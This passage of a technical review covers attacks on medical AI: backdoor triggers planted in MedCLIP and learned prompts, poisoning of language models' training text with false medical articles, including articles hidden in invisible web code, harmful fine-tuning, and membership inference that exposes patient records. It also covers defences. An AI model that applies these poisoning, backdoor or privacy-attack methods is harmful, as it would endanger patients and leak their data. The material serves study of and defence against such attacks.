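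Earlier models of this kind needed every image to come with its own report, but most medical image datasets had only diagnostic labels. Outside researchers could get CheXpert's 223,415 labelled training X-rays, for example, but not the reports. The earlier method also trained the models to treat another patient's report as a mismatch, even if it described the same disease.

MedCLIP separates the images from the reports and matches them by their medical content. Software lists which of 14 types of finding each image label and each sentence mentions. The target similarity between an image and a sentence is

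s = (l_img · l_txt) / (‖l_img‖ ‖l_txt‖)

where each l is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every finding present. The score is 1 if the findings are identical and 0 if they have none in common. Training then pushes each image towards the sentences with the highest scores.

This creates many more training examples. Two X-rays with reports, three more labelled X-rays and three more sentences give five images and five sentences, which can form 25 pairs. After training on 20,000 examples, MedCLIP outperformed an earlier model trained on about 200,000.

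A single wrong label also affects how the model matches an image with many sentences. If someone relabels an X-ray of pneumonia as normal, training pulls the image's representation towards every sentence about normal lungs in the batch and away from the sentences that correctly describe the X-ray.

### Planting a backdoor with mismatched pairs

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, used this weakness to put a backdoor in MedCLIP. Their attacker downloads the released model, trains it further, and uploads the altered version for others to use. The attacker therefore controls the weights and the extra training, as well as the images and labels. The data for the extra training came from MIMIC-CXR, which was also part of MedCLIP's original training set.

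The basic attack adds a trigger to some of the X-rays and mislabels them. An optional first step adjusts the image encoder so that clean images keep almost the same embeddings, while images with the trigger get very different ones. The team tried patches and a frequency trigger like FIBA's, with ResNet and ViT image encoders. They tested the altered models on two public X-ray collections, one for COVID-19 and one for pneumonia. The table gives attack success rates.

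| Test set and trigger | ResNet, wrong labels only | ResNet, both steps | ViT, wrong labels only | ViT, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, white square | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| COVID-19, frequency | 91% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Pneumonia, black square | 51% | 63% | 34% | 47% |
| Pneumonia, frequency | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The black square worked poorly as a trigger. Even some of its apparent successes may have been ordinary errors, because the model had only two answers to choose from and would sometimes have given the attacker's answer without the square.

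A test of batch size supports the team's explanation of how the attack works. The success rate dropped sharply when each training batch held a single image and its text, because there were no other sentences to match with the image. With four images in a batch, the success rate was close to its maximum.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much data the attacker had to poison: 0.05% in the abstract, 0.5% in the results and 5% in the conclusion. The list of experimental settings gives proportions from 0.05 to 0.2, which would be 5% to 20%, including 0.2 for the white square on COVID-19 images. These settings are the most specific description of what the team did, so the claim that 0.05% was enough for 99% success is probably a mistake.

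The effect on normal performance is also uncertain. With the white square and both steps, the ResNet version classified 80% of clean COVID-19 test images correctly. Wang and colleagues reported 85% for the original model on images from the same collection, although the two teams may have tested their models differently.

An attacker who could only alter a public dataset might still be able to use the wrong labels, because that part of the attack doesn't change MedCLIP's training method. But Jin and colleagues applied it to an already trained model and didn't test whether the backdoor would form during the original training on hundreds of thousands of X-rays.

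### Backdoors in learned prompts

A model like MedCLIP compares images with sentences, and its performance depends on their wording. For example, "A histopathology image of" followed by the name of a tissue may work better or worse than another phrase. Developers can replace these words with a learned prompt, a short set of numbers tuned on a few labelled images. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the prompt takes little compute to make and is easy to share.

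*BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) showed that a prompt can carry a backdoor. The attacker tunes the prompt and the trigger together, so that clean images still match the right description while images with the trigger match one the attacker chose. The trigger combines faint noise across the image with a small patch in one corner. In one test, the attacker poisoned eight of 288 tissue images (2.8%), and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

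*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, considers two attackers. The first is a company that makes prompts for hospitals. It receives clean, labelled images from a hospital, so it sees some private data, and it returns a prompt with a backdoor. The second attacker posts a prompt on a public site such as Hugging Face and needs nothing from the hospital. Both attackers control how the prompt is trained and must later add the trigger to a patient's image.

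The researchers tested four public models on three public X-ray datasets and three public tissue datasets. They used 32 images per class and a stated poisoning rate of 5%. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100% and was above 95% in ten. Accuracy on clean images usually changed little, but MedCLIP's accuracy on MIMIC-CXR fell from 59% to 47%. A hospital that knew what accuracy to expect might notice a drop of that size.

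A backdoor prompt made for one model can sometimes work on another, even when neither the prompt nor its trigger is retrained. In tests, attacks made for MedCLIP lost less than ten percentage points of success on BioMedCLIP, another model that can read X-rays, but attacks made for BioMedCLIP weakened considerably on MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, PLIP and QuiltNet, the result depended mainly on the dataset. On images of digestive tissue, the backdoor remained almost as effective, but accuracy on clean images fell so much that a hospital would have little reason to use the prompt, even if it never discovered the backdoor.

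### Repairing an infected prompt

Khan and colleagues also propose a defence, DePLe, for a hospital that has a suspect prompt and a small set of clean, labelled images. The hospital trains a new prompt from scratch to minimise

L_ce − L_fd

The first term is the classification error on the clean images. The second measures how far the new prompt's descriptions of the diseases are from the old prompt's. Subtracting it pushes the new prompt away from the old one, while the error term keeps classification accurate. The model stays frozen.

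| Model and test images | Attack success before | Attack success after DePLe |
|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 100% | 5% |
| MedCLIP, pneumonia X-rays | 100% | 33% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | 99% | 19% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 100% | 54% |
| BioMedCLIP, pneumonia X-rays | 100% | 31% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | 100% | 43% |
| PLIP, bowel tissue | 98% | 21% |
| PLIP, cell nuclei | 96% | 47% |
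| PLIP, digestive tissue | 97% | 37% |
| QuiltNet, bowel tissue | 96% | 67% |
| QuiltNet, cell nuclei | 91% | 52% |
| QuiltNet, digestive tissue | 82% | 66% |

The defence greatly weakened the attack in most settings, but the attack's success rate stayed above 30% in nine of the 12. Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary errors, since a clean model also misclassifies some images as the attacker's chosen disease. The noise may cause others. Although the new prompt never learned from images with the trigger, the attacker had tuned the noise to the frozen image encoder, which the hospital was still using. If so, the remaining attack works partly like an evasion attack, and replacing the prompt can't stop it completely.

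Accuracy on clean images improved in nine settings, fell by less than one percentage point in two, and fell by about six points for BioMedCLIP on pneumonia X-rays. The team also tried cleaning each image before giving it to the model, for example by blurring or compressing it. This was less reliable, although compression beat DePLe on two of the QuiltNet datasets. The team has not yet tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get around it.

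### Joint training on a frozen public model

In federated transfer learning, a central server trains a model on public data and freezes the layers that detect visual features. Hospitals then train only the last layers, which turn those features into a diagnosis, on their private records. This should make a backdoor harder to plant, because a dishonest hospital can't teach the frozen layers to recognise a new trigger.

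*Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology and other universities, describes a way around this obstacle. The attacker is one of the participants, who can read the public data and the public model, and can read, alter and train on their own records. They can't change the public data or see anyone else's records.

The attacker uses the public data to create a trigger, a pattern that condenses the features of the target class, which the frozen layers already recognise. The attacker then uses Grad-CAM, which Nwadike and colleagues had proposed for finding triggers, to locate the part of an image that matters most to the model, and puts the pattern there.

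The main tests used everyday photographs, house numbers and traffic signs. With one dishonest participant in ten and a poisoning rate of about 1%, the attack succeeded between 69% and 91% of the time, compared with less than 5% for simple fixed triggers. The server was running FoolsGold, a defence that gives less influence to participants whose updates are too similar. The honest participants' updates were similar because they were learning the same task, so FoolsGold reduced their influence and gave full weight to the attacker's updates.

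In further tests on three public medical datasets, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on bowel-cancer tissue, 97% on retinal scans and 77% on kidney cells. The trigger often covered the main subject of the image, which a doctor could notice. Attacks with triggers that blended in better succeeded between 61% and 97% of the time.

In every test, the researchers split one dataset in half to make the "public" and "private" data, so the attacker's public images came from the same source as the other participants' records. They acknowledge that real public data may differ more from the private records, but they did not measure how much that would weaken the attack.

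### What each attacker had to control

In all five attacks, someone has to add the trigger to a patient's image before the model processes it. The attackers needed very different kinds of access during training.

| Attack | What the attacker controlled in training | Result of later training on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels on X-rays | 40% of the images and their labels | Not tested |
| FIBA | 10% to 30% of the images and their labels, plus decoys | Not tested |
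| Mismatched pairs in MedCLIP | A released model and its further training | Not tested |
| Learned prompts | The training of the prompt | A new prompt cut success to between 5% and 67% |
| Federated transfer learning | One participant's records and local training | Success fell by about 5% |

Only the first two attacks resemble what someone could do by altering a public dataset, and they used high poisoning rates. If a fifth of a hospital's skin images were public, an attacker using FIBA would have to alter half of those public images, or all of them to include the decoys as well.

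### Whether clean private images remove the backdoor

None of these studies tested the usual remedy, which is to continue training the whole model on a hospital's own clean images. This is a serious gap for the altered MedCLIP models that Jin and colleagues tested, because a hospital might well fine-tune MedCLIP before use. The FIBA paper tested removing the parts of the network that responded least to clean images. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after 80% of those parts were removed in one layer, but the paper did not report retraining the model afterwards.

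In one experiment in the federated study, the attacker left after ten rounds and the honest participants continued training for another ten. The backdoor's success rate on the non-medical images fell by an average of only 5%. However, the honest participants could retrain only the last layers, and their clean images provided little training signal against a trigger made from genuine features of the target class.

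The prompt defence also leaves most of the model unchanged. This suits a backdoor in the prompt, but it may do little if someone has tampered with the image encoder, as in the two-step attack on MedCLIP. A hospital that trained only a prompt or a last layer would keep the altered encoder. Retraining the whole model might work better, but when Jiang and colleagues tried that on brain signals, it weakened the backdoor without reliably removing it.

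## False medical information in the training text of language models

If a language model's training text contains enough false articles about a vaccine, the model may repeat their claims to anyone who asks about the vaccine. The attacker only has to publish the articles where a developer will collect them. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model that reads scans also has to get the trigger into a patient's scan.

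### Where each kind of text enters

A language model gets most of its general knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Some hospitals add their own notes at this stage. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of hospital records from NYU Langone Health in New York and 627 billion tokens of internet text. About 89% of the training text therefore came from outside the hospital. GatorTronGPT was trained the same way, with the Pile as its public text.

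Other developers take a general model and continue its pretraining on medical literature. *DxDirector* describes a diagnostic model built by further training Meta's Llama-2-7B on 35,000 clinical guideline articles, 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers. *BioMamba* describes a training mix of 80% PubMed, 10% Wikipedia and 10% web pages. Such a mix exposes the model to web text a second time, because the general model had already trained on it.

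Fine-tuning is the last stage of training and often uses private notes. The Lang1 team fine-tuned its models on notes labelled with outcomes, such as whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days. Before this step, the models' predictions on the team's hospital tasks were close to random guessing. A false article about a vaccine would therefore probably affect a model that only predicts readmissions less than one that answers medical questions.

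### False articles in the Pile

The best-known test of this attack is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Daniel Alber and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2025. They simulated an attack on the Pile, which combines medical sources such as PubMed with general web text. The attacker could get articles into the public collection but did not need to see the model or control its training. The experiment did not add private hospital notes. Alber and seven co-authors, including Eric Oermann, later worked on Lang1.

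Researchers used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In the test with the smallest share of false text, 2,000 articles about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Clinicians judged the harm without knowing which model had written each passage.

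TechSpot reports that, with the same share of false text, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. This proportion is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, which is an increase. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted.

Accounts differ on which models the team poisoned. NYU Langone Health, where Oermann works, says they were GPT-4 and Llama 2. But in the passage that TechSpot quotes, Llama 2 appears only in an estimate that poisoning its 70-billion-parameter version would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. Outsiders also cannot repeat GPT-4's pretraining, so the team most likely trained its own, smaller models.

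A real attacker would have to publish the articles before a developer collected the text. According to NYU Langone Health, the team showed that a web page could carry a fake article in code that visitors do not see. One example was an invented study claiming that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia. However, the 0.001% figure refers to false text that reached the training set, and developers filter what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that earlier studies ignored this filtering. They developed a way to estimate how much planted text survives it, and concluded that public comment sections are a possible route into training data.

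### How small is 0.001%?

False articles that make up a tiny share of all the training text can be a much larger share of the text on their subject. Suppose that genuine writing about vaccines makes up 0.01% of a collection of 100 billion tokens, or 10 million tokens. Adding one million tokens of false articles about vaccines would increase the collection by only 0.001%, but those articles would then be about 9% of its text on vaccines.

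In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four general models on true and false statements about 52 subjects, to measure how the proportion of false statements affected the models' answers. The attacker chose that proportion, and the training text included no private data. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer on 5–9% of the questions. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

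The share of poisoned documents matters more here than it did for the 250-document backdoor, because the training text also contains accurate articles that contradict a false claim about a vaccine. The estimate of 40,000 articles for Llama 2 also relies on the assumption that the share matters, since it scales the number of articles in proportion to the amount of training text.

Adding hospital notes would do little to reduce the share of false text. If 0.001% of the Pile were false, the share in GatorTronGPT's whole training set would be 0.0007%. How often the hospital's notes contradict the false claim matters more, and that cannot be inferred from the size of the dataset.

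### Why medical benchmarks missed the poisoning

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, probably because these tests cover all of medicine. If 1% of the questions were about vaccines and a poisoned model got all of them wrong, its score would fall by at most one percentage point. Many benchmarks are also multiple choice, and a model may pick the right option from a list but still include a false claim when it writes advice.

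Extra training can lower a model's benchmark score even when the training text is true, so a fall in the score can be mistaken for a sign of poisoning. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued pretraining a general model on false statements about the spleen, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 8 percentage points. A copy trained on true statements scored only 0.2 points higher, so almost all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the false content.

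### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes instead of searching its training text. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software compares the medical claims in an answer with the graph and flags any that the graph does not support. The method can check any model's answers because it does not need the weights, and it runs in nearly real time on ordinary computers.

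The check caught 91.9% of harmful content in the team's tests, so it missed about one harmful passage in 12. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) also gives the check's F1 score, 85.7%. This score combines the share of harmful content caught with precision, which is the share of flagged passages that were harmful. The two figures imply a precision of about 80%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm.

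False alarms could be far more common in a hospital, where most answers would be harmless. If half the test passages were harmful, the precision figure would imply that the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if a hospital's model wrote 10,000 answers and 100 were harmful, the check would catch 92 harmful answers and flag more than 2,200 harmless ones. Doctors might soon start to ignore the warnings.

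A knowledge graph is also better suited to general facts than to decisions about one patient. Ibuprofen relieves pain, so a graph could support that claim even when the patient has kidney disease and should not take the drug. The graph needs regular updates, or it may flag correct advice that is based on new research.

### Wrong treatments in answers about breast cancer

Das and colleagues tested a more specific attack on a model that combined public and private data, a version of BioGPT further trained on Mayo Clinic notes. They made the poisoned text by asking GPT-3.5-turbo to answer questions about breast cancer care and include a chosen wrong term. The answers were grammatical and looked like ordinary medical answers, and the attacker could add them to the training data without seeing the model's weights. They then fine-tuned BioGPT on these examples, both with and without the earlier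 training on Mayo notes.

The poisoned models put the chosen terms into their answers much more often than the clean ones. When the team asked what to prescribe for diarrhoea, one model recommended Mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some cancer treatments, instead of the correct answer, loperamide. Its answer included the claim that Mesna's protective effect reduces the risk of diarrhoea. Another answer recommended benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, for a patient having trouble passing urine.

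Das and colleagues concluded that standard measures can hardly distinguish the poisoned answers from clean ones. This is true of fluency, since by one measure the poisoned version of the Mayo model produced more predictable text than the clean version. But the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 1.00 to 0.73, so a hospital with its own list of correct answers might notice the change. Das and colleagues don't report how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

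The team's other attack edited the weights directly to replace one association, such as pain and Tylenol, with another. This reduced the overlap to 0.31, and the answers were less coherent. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar method that changed 1.1% of a model's weights and was tested on 1,025 false biomedical facts. Neither method alters training text, so a hospital would be exposed only if it used a model that someone else had tampered with.

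The edited models name the wrong drug in answers to ordinary questions, even without a secret phrase in the prompt, although Das and colleagues call them backdoored. Both of their attacks give the model a false belief, meaning a tendency to give a false answer in normal use.

### Larger changes through fine-tuning

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows how far fine-tuning can change a model's advice. The team had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 MIMIC-III discharge notes, and used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The attacker could read the training notes, wrote harmful answers for them, and controlled the fine-tuning. The team used no private hospital data.

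The attack was meant to make the models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, and order unnecessary tests. The table shows how often three of the models made each recommendation after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned answers. PMC-Llama is a medical model, and the other two are general models.

| Model | Vaccine, clean | Vaccine, poisoned | Drug combination, clean | Drug combination, poisoned | Ultrasound, clean | Ultrasound, poisoned |
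|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 36.3% | 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% | 23.9% | 84.6% |

Some of the advice was dangerous only for certain patients, such as ibuprofen for people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models also gave plausible reasons for their advice, which could make the errors harder to spot. Even GPT-4 correctly identified less than 1% of responses when asked to tell clean answers from malicious ones.

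Benchmark scores were again of little use for detecting the poisoning. On MedQA, a set of exam-style questions, GPT-4o scored 81.9% after clean training on the vaccine task and 78.9% after poisoned training. For the test-ordering task, the poisoned version scored slightly higher than the clean one. The largest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for the drug task on another benchmark.

This attack needed a lot of poisoned data. The harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set grew, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. Every clean example showed the model how to answer the same kind of question correctly. A few bad answers in a large public fine-tuning set would probably do much less damage than the table suggests, unless they were the only answers on their subject.

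### When a direct question misses a false belief

A false belief should be easier to find than a triggered backdoor such as BadCLM's, because a tester can simply ask about the subject.

Tian and Rizoiu found that a model's answer to a direct question about a fact may not show how the model uses that fact. They gave eight general models extra training on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. The attacker controlled this training, which included no medical or private data. In direct comparisons, the models ranked the false capital above the true one at least 95.8% of the time.

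The researchers then asked the models yes-or-no questions, and a fixed program used the answers to choose a capital from eight cities. The program chose the false capital only between 2.7% and 21.3% of the time. It also sometimes chose the false capital when the model still preferred the true one. After the smallest model was trained on fewer false statements, such cases made up 26 of the 63 choices that changed from the true capital to the false one.

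Another experiment trained models on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183.

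If a hospital checked a model for medical misinformation by searching its answers for a false statistic about a vaccine's side effects, it might approve a model that no longer repeated the number but still described the vaccine as dangerous.

### Whether private notes correct the errors

None of these medical experiments tested whether a hospital can remove false information from a poisoned public model by fine-tuning it on the hospital's own clean notes. Das and colleagues came closest, but they trained on the Mayo notes first and added the poisoned examples afterwards, so the notes could not have corrected the effects of the poisoning.

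Tian and Rizoiu tried two kinds of clean training on models that had learned false capitals for some countries. In one test, the new text left out those countries, and false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the correct facts worked much better in direct comparisons of the capitals, where the models preferred the right one at least 96.4% of the time.

But correcting the facts did not always repair the decisions based on them. In the yes-or-no task, the corrected models led to the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. Models that had never learned the false facts scored 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had originally been added beside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Adding false statements beside true ones is closer to what an attacker could do by publishing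 false articles, since the accurate articles would still be there.

On many subjects, hospital notes may contain little that contradicts false medical claims. A note might record that a patient had a vaccine, but it would rarely explain that the vaccine is safe. Notes could be more useful for correcting false claims about everyday treatments. For example, thousands of records of patients taking loperamide for diarrhoea might weaken a model's false link between diarrhoea and Mesna. A direct test would be to poison a public model, fine-tune it on clean private notes, and check both its answers and the decisions based on them.

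### How well the results apply to newer models

BioGPT is based on the old GPT-2 design, and Alber and colleagues tested pretraining on the Pile. If developers start from a recent general model, it has already been trained on a much larger amount of accurate medical text, which might make a small number of false articles less effective. However, Yang, Jin and colleagues found Llama-3.3 easier to corrupt than the Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o no more resistant than GPT-4. Those tests used heavily poisoned fine-tuning data, so they do not show whether poisoning 0.001% of the pretraining text would still be enough to corrupt a recent model.

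Some evidence suggests that recent models resist obvious medical errors, but it comes from attacks that poison the documents a model retrieves when it answers, not its training text. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied this kind of attack with models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They report that models often reject or correct blunt medical errors, so their attack used subtler changes, such as understating how serious a finding was. A poisoned document affects only the answers that use it, whereas poisoned training text changes a model's weights and can affect its answers long after someone deletes the text. If models also resist blunt errors in training text, crude false articles may have become less of a threat than believable ones about questions on which doctors could reasonably disagree.

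## Attacks that use public data to expose private patient records

Public data can help an attacker find out whose records a hospital used to train its model, and sometimes recover the records themselves. The most studied attack is membership inference, in which the attacker uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given person's record was in the training set. The attacker usually has a copy of the record already, so they learn only that the hospital trained on it.

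### Why membership can reveal a diagnosis

The fact that a person's data was used to train a model is sensitive when only certain patients could have been in the training set. The Technical University of Munich's release *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A routine blood test doesn't show that someone has cancer. But an attacker who learns that the model was trained on a particular person's test can infer that the person probably has or had the disease. An insurer that learned this could raise the person's premiums years after they recovered.

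Ben Glocker of Imperial College London points out in an article by Ntumba that membership in the training data reveals much less about a person if the model was trained on a broad population. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) says that a match can also show where someone received care, and that the attack would be far more worrying if it needed much less information about the person.

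Adding public data to the training set does little to hide the hospital's patients. An attacker can search the public data for a patient's record. If the record isn't there but a membership inference attack indicates that the model was trained on it, the record probably came from the hospital's private data.

### Comparison models and the target's score

A model is usually more confident about records it trained on, so the simplest attack flags every record on which the model's error is very small as training data. But this can also flag easy records that the model never trained on. For example, almost any model will be confident about a clear X-ray of healthy lungs.

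Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this problem by judging each record against comparison models, which researchers usually call shadow models. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the hospital's, for example from a public X-ray archive.
2. They train many comparison models, some with the target record and some without it.
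3. They measure how well each model predicts the record's correct label, and fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
4. They give the record to the hospital's model and check which curve fits the result better.

The record's score is the ratio

Λ = p(s | trained with the record) / p(s | trained without it)

where s measures how well the hospital's model predicts the correct label. Suppose the comparison models give the right diagnosis with about 95% confidence if they trained on the X-ray and about 80% if they didn't. If the hospital's model gives 94%, the record was probably in its training set. For an easy X-ray, both groups might give 99%, and the attacker would learn nothing.

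The attacker needs the record and its label, a surrogate dataset, and query access to the model, but doesn't have to alter the model or its training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) notes that the attack is almost as effective when the comparison models share no records with the target model, though both sets of records still come from the same distribution. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced shadow models, reports 90% accuracy against Google-trained models of shopping records even when the attacker's data was entirely synthetic. On a dataset of Texas hospital discharges, accuracy was over 70%.

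### Why average accuracy misleads

Accuracy figures like these can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues tested the simplest attack on a model trained on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where the attacker should have been most confident that the images were in the training data.

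A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training set. "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" (Carlini et al., 2022) argues that researchers should report an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead of its average accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of records in the training set that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an average accuracy barely above 50%, yet it reveals that those few people's records were in the training set.

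An attack that infers whether a person was in the training set can have a low false-positive rate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a person was in the set. If the attack has a true-positive rate of 7% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a flag raises that chance to only about 41%.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that most tests overstate the attacker's success. They gave the attacker 256 comparison models but made other conditions more realistic. Developers used standard methods to prevent overfitting, which is when a model fits its training records much better than new ones. The attacker had to choose the threshold for flagging a record as training data without seeing the target model's scores on its training records,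 and at most 10% of the candidate records were in the training data.

The attack became much weaker, and its flags, which had almost always been right, became considerably less reliable. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the leak further. At very low false-positive rates, the attack also flagged quite different records when the team repeated the training. None of the four public datasets was medical.

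### Risk to individual patients

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the risk to each patient separately in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*. They report in their *Nature* abstract that attacks could succeed almost perfectly against some patients even when the average result was close to random guessing.

The team attacked models built on seven established medical datasets, each with a different type of data. One contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The attacker could query the model, held the patient's record, and had other models trained on the same type of data, but altered nothing. The accounts of the study don't describe any training set that combined a hospital's private records with public ones.

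Patients from underrepresented groups were more exposed. The abstract defines these groups by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex and the way the images were taken. Digital Health Insights' *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks* (2026) compares each group's share of the highest-risk records in one emergency-department dataset with its share of the whole dataset.

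| Group | Excess among the highest-risk records |
|---|---|
| Patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes | 126% |
| Black patients | 31% |
| Patients with cancer | 18% |

If Medicaid patients made up 20% of that dataset, they would make up about 45% of the highest-risk records.

Larger models put more patients at risk. Digital Health Insights reports that the share of patients facing near-perfect attacks rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. It gives the lower figure for the smallest "datasets", but is evidently comparing small and large models. Knolle and colleagues did not establish whether the same patients would be the most exposed to other kinds of privacy attack.

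### Public image encoders and small private models

A later study, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), comes closer to how many hospitals work. Askari and Golnari froze three publicly available image encoders and trained only a small classifier on top, either linear or a slightly larger neural network. The training images came from public chest X-ray collections, which stood in for a hospital's private ones.

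For each combination, the researchers trained 200 classifiers on random halves of 10,500 patients, so every patient was in exactly 100 of the training sets. They calculated an AUROC for each patient, which is the chance that a classifier trained on the patient's record gives it a higher score than a classifier trained without it. For patients with several X-rays, they used the most exposed one. When they assigned membership at random as a check, only 1% of patients had an AUROC above about 0.61, so an AUROC of 0.9 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

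The table shows the results on CheXpert.

| Encoder and classifier | AUROC for diagnosis | Overall AUROC of the attack | Patients at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6% |
| DINOv2, neural network | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
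| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

The neural networks exposed far more patients but diagnosed no better. In a single run with RAD-DINO, cutting the neural network's training from 30 passes through the data to five reduced the share of highly exposed patients from 59.3% to 2.9%, with no loss of diagnostic performance. This fits with Jebreel and Sánchez's finding about overfitting. Starting from a public pretrained model did not protect patients enough by itself.

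RAD-DINO had already trained on CheXpert images, so its figures may be unusually high. On the National Institutes of Health X-rays, its neural network left 16.8% of patients at 0.9 or above.

Askari and Golnari also examined why some patients were more exposed. An encoder's output can reveal a patient's age, sex and race, but how clearly it revealed them was almost unrelated to the patient's risk. Removing much of this information did not change the leak. Patients with many findings, rare findings or X-rays unlike anyone else's were more exposed, but most of the variation remained unexplained. Group size may also account for some of the differences that Knolle and colleagues found.

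### Mislabelled copies of a patient's record

Poisoning can put ordinary patients at risk as well. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker who can add a few records to the training set can tell much more reliably whether another person's record is in it.

The attacker adds copies of the target record with the wrong label. The genuine record, if the hospital has it, contradicts these copies and so has a large effect on the model. Correctly labelled copies would make membership harder to detect, because the model would be confident about the record whether or not the hospital had it.

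The effect is easiest to see in a model that labels an image by a majority vote of its three nearest neighbours in the training set. The attacker adds one correctly labelled copy of the target image, one mislabelled copy, and a slightly altered version with the same wrong label. If the hospital has the genuine record, the target's three nearest neighbours are that record and the two exact copies, so the right label wins by two votes to one. If it doesn't, the altered image becomes the third neighbour and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore use the model's label for the target to determine with certainty whether the record is in the hospital's data.

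The same principle works on neural networks, though less neatly. Models gave one CIFAR-10 picture of a ship at least 99.98% confidence whether or not it was in the training set. With 16 mislabelled copies added, confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% when the original was present and never exceeded 2.4% when it was absent.

The team tested 250 target images, training each model on a random half of CIFAR-10 (about 25,000 images). The attacker had each target image and its correct label, and could add records and query the finished model, but could not change existing records or control training. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each target raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the attack flagged the person with a 1% prior chance of membership, the probability that their record was in the training data would now be about 86%, up from 41%.

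The attack improved most on the images that had been hardest to identify. Among the safest 5%, four copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. A patient could therefore lose the protection of having a typical X-ray. With 16 copies, the attacker did nearly as well without comparison models as with them, and so would no longer need a surrogate dataset.

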